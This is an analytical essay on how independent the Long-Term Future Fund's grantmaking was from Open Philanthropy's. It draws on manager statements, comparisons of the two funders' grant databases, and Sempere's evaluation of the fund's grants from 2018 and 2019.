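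Some managers did disagree with Open Philanthropy's funding decisions. Habryka told Zhang's audience that he had "many disagreements" with them. Zhang guessed that in 2021 and 2022, when the LTFF was trying to use a funding bar similar to Open Philanthropy's, LTFF managers would have rated their own grants as better per dollar, while a typical Open Philanthropy staff member would have preferred Open Philanthropy's. If this is right, the two groups had somewhat different ideas about which projects were best. But people tend to favor their own decisions, so some of that difference would probably appear between any two funders.

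The managers' day jobs are better evidence that the fund judged differently. Most of them mainly did direct work on the problems the fund addressed. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh still considered this an advantage. Open Philanthropy had only one full-time grantmaker for technical AI safety, so the LTFF could probably draw on more specialist knowledge when it assessed technical proposals.

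In biosecurity, by contrast, the LTFF had no technical expert and relied on outside specialists, according to the appeal. Zhang sometimes asked Open Philanthropy about biosecurity projects. The LTFF was probably most independent in AI safety, where it made most of its grants, and less independent in fields where it had to rely on outside expertise.

A few of the LTFF's past grants resemble the ones that Good Ventures was later expected to refuse. The fund gave Manifold Markets $200,000 to build its prediction website, and Parikh believed that the fund had supported some work on digital sentience. These grants show that the managers were open to such projects. But the fund made them before Good Ventures narrowed its interests in 2024, so they don't show that Open Philanthropy would have turned the projects down at the time.

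### What the two funders had in common

The EAIF's spending target of $800,000 a month, which Linch based on Open Philanthropy's bar for community projects, reveals little about how closely the LTFF's choices followed Open Philanthropy's. The EAIF is the LTFF's sister fund, and the target determined how much it hoped to spend, not which projects it would choose.

The other is Open Philanthropy's condition that the funds keep operating much as before during the match. The condition may have delayed new programmes, but there is no sign that it affected decisions about particular applicants.

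Rebecca Kagan's worry that money moved mainly within existing social circles is more serious. Suppose two funders ask the same well-known researcher about an applicant, and the researcher wrongly says the applicant is unreliable. Both funders reject the project because of one person's mistake, though they appear to have judged it independently. This could happen even if the funders had entirely different donors and staff.

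A commenter called xccf had made a broader version of this criticism under Bergal's 2021 appeal, arguing that the LTFF was choosing work that its managers expected other people to consider good, which was "a recipe for herd behavior". Academic reviewers have more time and often more experience, and they can examine finished research instead of a proposal. Yet xccf pointed to a list of 34 cases in which they had rejected research that later won a Nobel Prize. A small fund might be even more likely to turn away original thinkers. Applicants would also learn what the managers liked and adapt to it, so the field's views could become more uniform over time.

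The commenter suggested supporting anyone talented enough and worrying less about the details of their project. Bergal agreed that talent mattered a lot, and said the fund sometimes supported people whose immediate plans did not excite it. She would not go further because she worried about weak work in a young field. The exchange doesn't show how often the LTFF rejected good but unfashionable projects, since the fund did not publish its rejections. But if xccf was right, a second funder that looked for the same signs of promise as the first would have missed many of the same people.

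Linch and Parikh wrote that EA Funds would support plausible worldviews that few other grantmakers represented, but acknowledged "substantial overlap" with Open Philanthropy's worldview. They added that people at EA Funds disagreed about how hard to try to diversify away from it.

Some managers wanted to reach beyond their usual circles. Zhang hoped for more applications from outside Western Europe and the English-speaking countries. He said the fund had supported few people in developing countries mainly because few had sent relevant applications. Eth thought many academics might be willing to work on AI alignment but disliked effective altruism or the rationalist community, or did not fit in with them. He wanted other ways for these academics to enter the field. More such applicants would have given the LTFF a better chance to find projects that neither its managers nor Open Philanthropy's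 staff knew about.

### Comparing the public lists of grants

Both funders published databases of their grants, so a simple test would be to count how many of the LTFF's named recipients in 2022 also appear in Open Philanthropy's database, then repeat the count for the years after the separation. If the LTFF had become more independent, one might expect the proportion of shared recipients to fall.

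Both funders supported MIRI and CEA in the early years, and both supported the MATS training programme, which received $316,000 from the LTFF. Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of the two funders, and even a careful one could easily mislead.

Most LTFF recipients are unlikely to appear under their own names in Open Philanthropy's database. In a sample of 48 grants that the LTFF listed for the second and third quarters of 2023, the median was about $17,000 and the largest was $121,575. The list omitted the recipient's name for 11 of the grants, and at most three of the rest went to organisations. Open Philanthropy could have supported some of the same people indirectly, through an employer, a university or a fellowship. Zhang noted that Open Philanthropy might count a whole programme, such as its Century Fellowship, as one grant where the LTFF would count many.

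A search by name would also miss people whose earlier training Open Philanthropy had helped pay for. Five of the 15 LTFF grants in the third-quarter sample paid people to continue research they had begun at MATS.

Open Philanthropy's database is also incomplete. It listed grants only after a delay, and Zhang guessed that it left out 10% to 40% of its grants on long-term risks. Neither database shows rejections, so a project missing from one may have been rejected or never submitted.

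The number of shared recipients in 2022 is also hard to compare with the number in later years. Under the fixed grants, the LTFF had cut back on evaluating organisations that Open Philanthropy already funded, which reduced the number of shared recipients even though the two funders were closely connected. Zhang hoped that the match would remove the reason for this policy. Shared recipients might therefore have become more common after 2023 because the LTFF was freer to form its own opinion of those organisations, although a higher count would look like a loss of independence.

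A fairer test would give both funders the same applications and record their decisions before they spoke to each other. If each rejected 50 out of 100, and 45 of those rejections were the same, the correlation between their decisions would be 0.8. If only 25 were the same, it would be 0.

One reader at Zhang's session asked the LTFF to publish the applications it would have funded with more money, preferably with its scores, so that other donors could support them directly. This would have supplied a little of this evidence. Parikh asked whether donors needed to know who the applicants were, or only wanted to see the kinds of project. The reader wanted real projects, because the LTFF's approval would be a strong signal to donors. Publishing them would have helped the applicants, but it would also have encouraged other funders to copy the LTFF's judgement, and so made their decisions more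 alike.

### Evaluations of past grants

An unusual grant counts in the LTFF's favour only if it turns out well. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) was the most direct attempt to check whether the fund's grants did. It covered the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so that every recipient had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient and judged whether the project had done as well as expected.

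| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but added that it might be about right for a fund that deliberately took risks. The table shows a somewhat higher rate, with at least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) doing as well as expected or better. Those grants received 41% of the money. If all six projects with unknown outcomes had also succeeded, the success rate would be 74%.

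The unknown projects received more than a third of the money. Sempere at first suspected they had failed, but followed up on some and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, was one of the successes. He received $39,000 when his videos averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. That seemed cheap, but nobody knew how many viewers later became researchers or donors.

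Sempere judged that a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a meeting place for rationalists and effective altruists in Moscow, did as well as expected. Its organiser said the money had kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved its events online. Sempere relied heavily on the organiser's account because sources in Russian were not easy to check.

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest. That makes 28 grants in the two rounds. Four were from November 2018, so the April 2019 round seems to have had about 24, not the 13 that Bergal later counted.

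People who had already done similar work succeeded more often. Sempere saw a possible pattern in which people first prove themselves through unpaid work and are then easier to fund. But a fund that relied on this pattern would miss people who could not afford to start without pay, and other funders could just as easily spot those who had proved themselves. By supporting beginners, the LTFF may have lowered its success rate but found people whom others would have missed.

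The evaluation can't show whether the LTFF chose better than Open Philanthropy, because Sempere did not score any of Open Philanthropy's grants. Sempere also worked quickly and mostly from public information. The two rounds came before Bergal joined the LTFF and before Open Philanthropy's first listed award to it. Sempere shared a private version with some of the fund's managers, and a few of them found it at least somewhat useful. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any large donor had already done a similar evaluation.

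EA Funds planned a better test in 2023. Zhang and Parikh wrote that they were working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants from the LTFF and the EAIF. They wanted to know how the grants compared with Open Philanthropy's and which kinds had achieved most. The evaluation's depth would depend partly on EA Funds' operating budget. It is unclear whether the investigators finished or published any results. In September, Zhang wrote that good grantmakers ought to have careful evaluations of past grants and detailed estimates of their value, but that funders across effective altruism "aren't very competent".

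In its 2023 assessment, Giving What We Can looked more at how the LTFF made decisions than at what its grants had achieved. It asked for better records, which would also have helped later evaluators tell whether a manager had formed an independent view of a project or relied on somebody else's.

The Risks and Resilience Fund had split its budget between the LTFF and a Longview fund. Longview was also closing that fund in 2026, so donors were losing both funds that Giving What We Can had recommended in this area. Giving What We Can approached eight candidates for new evaluations that year, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready.
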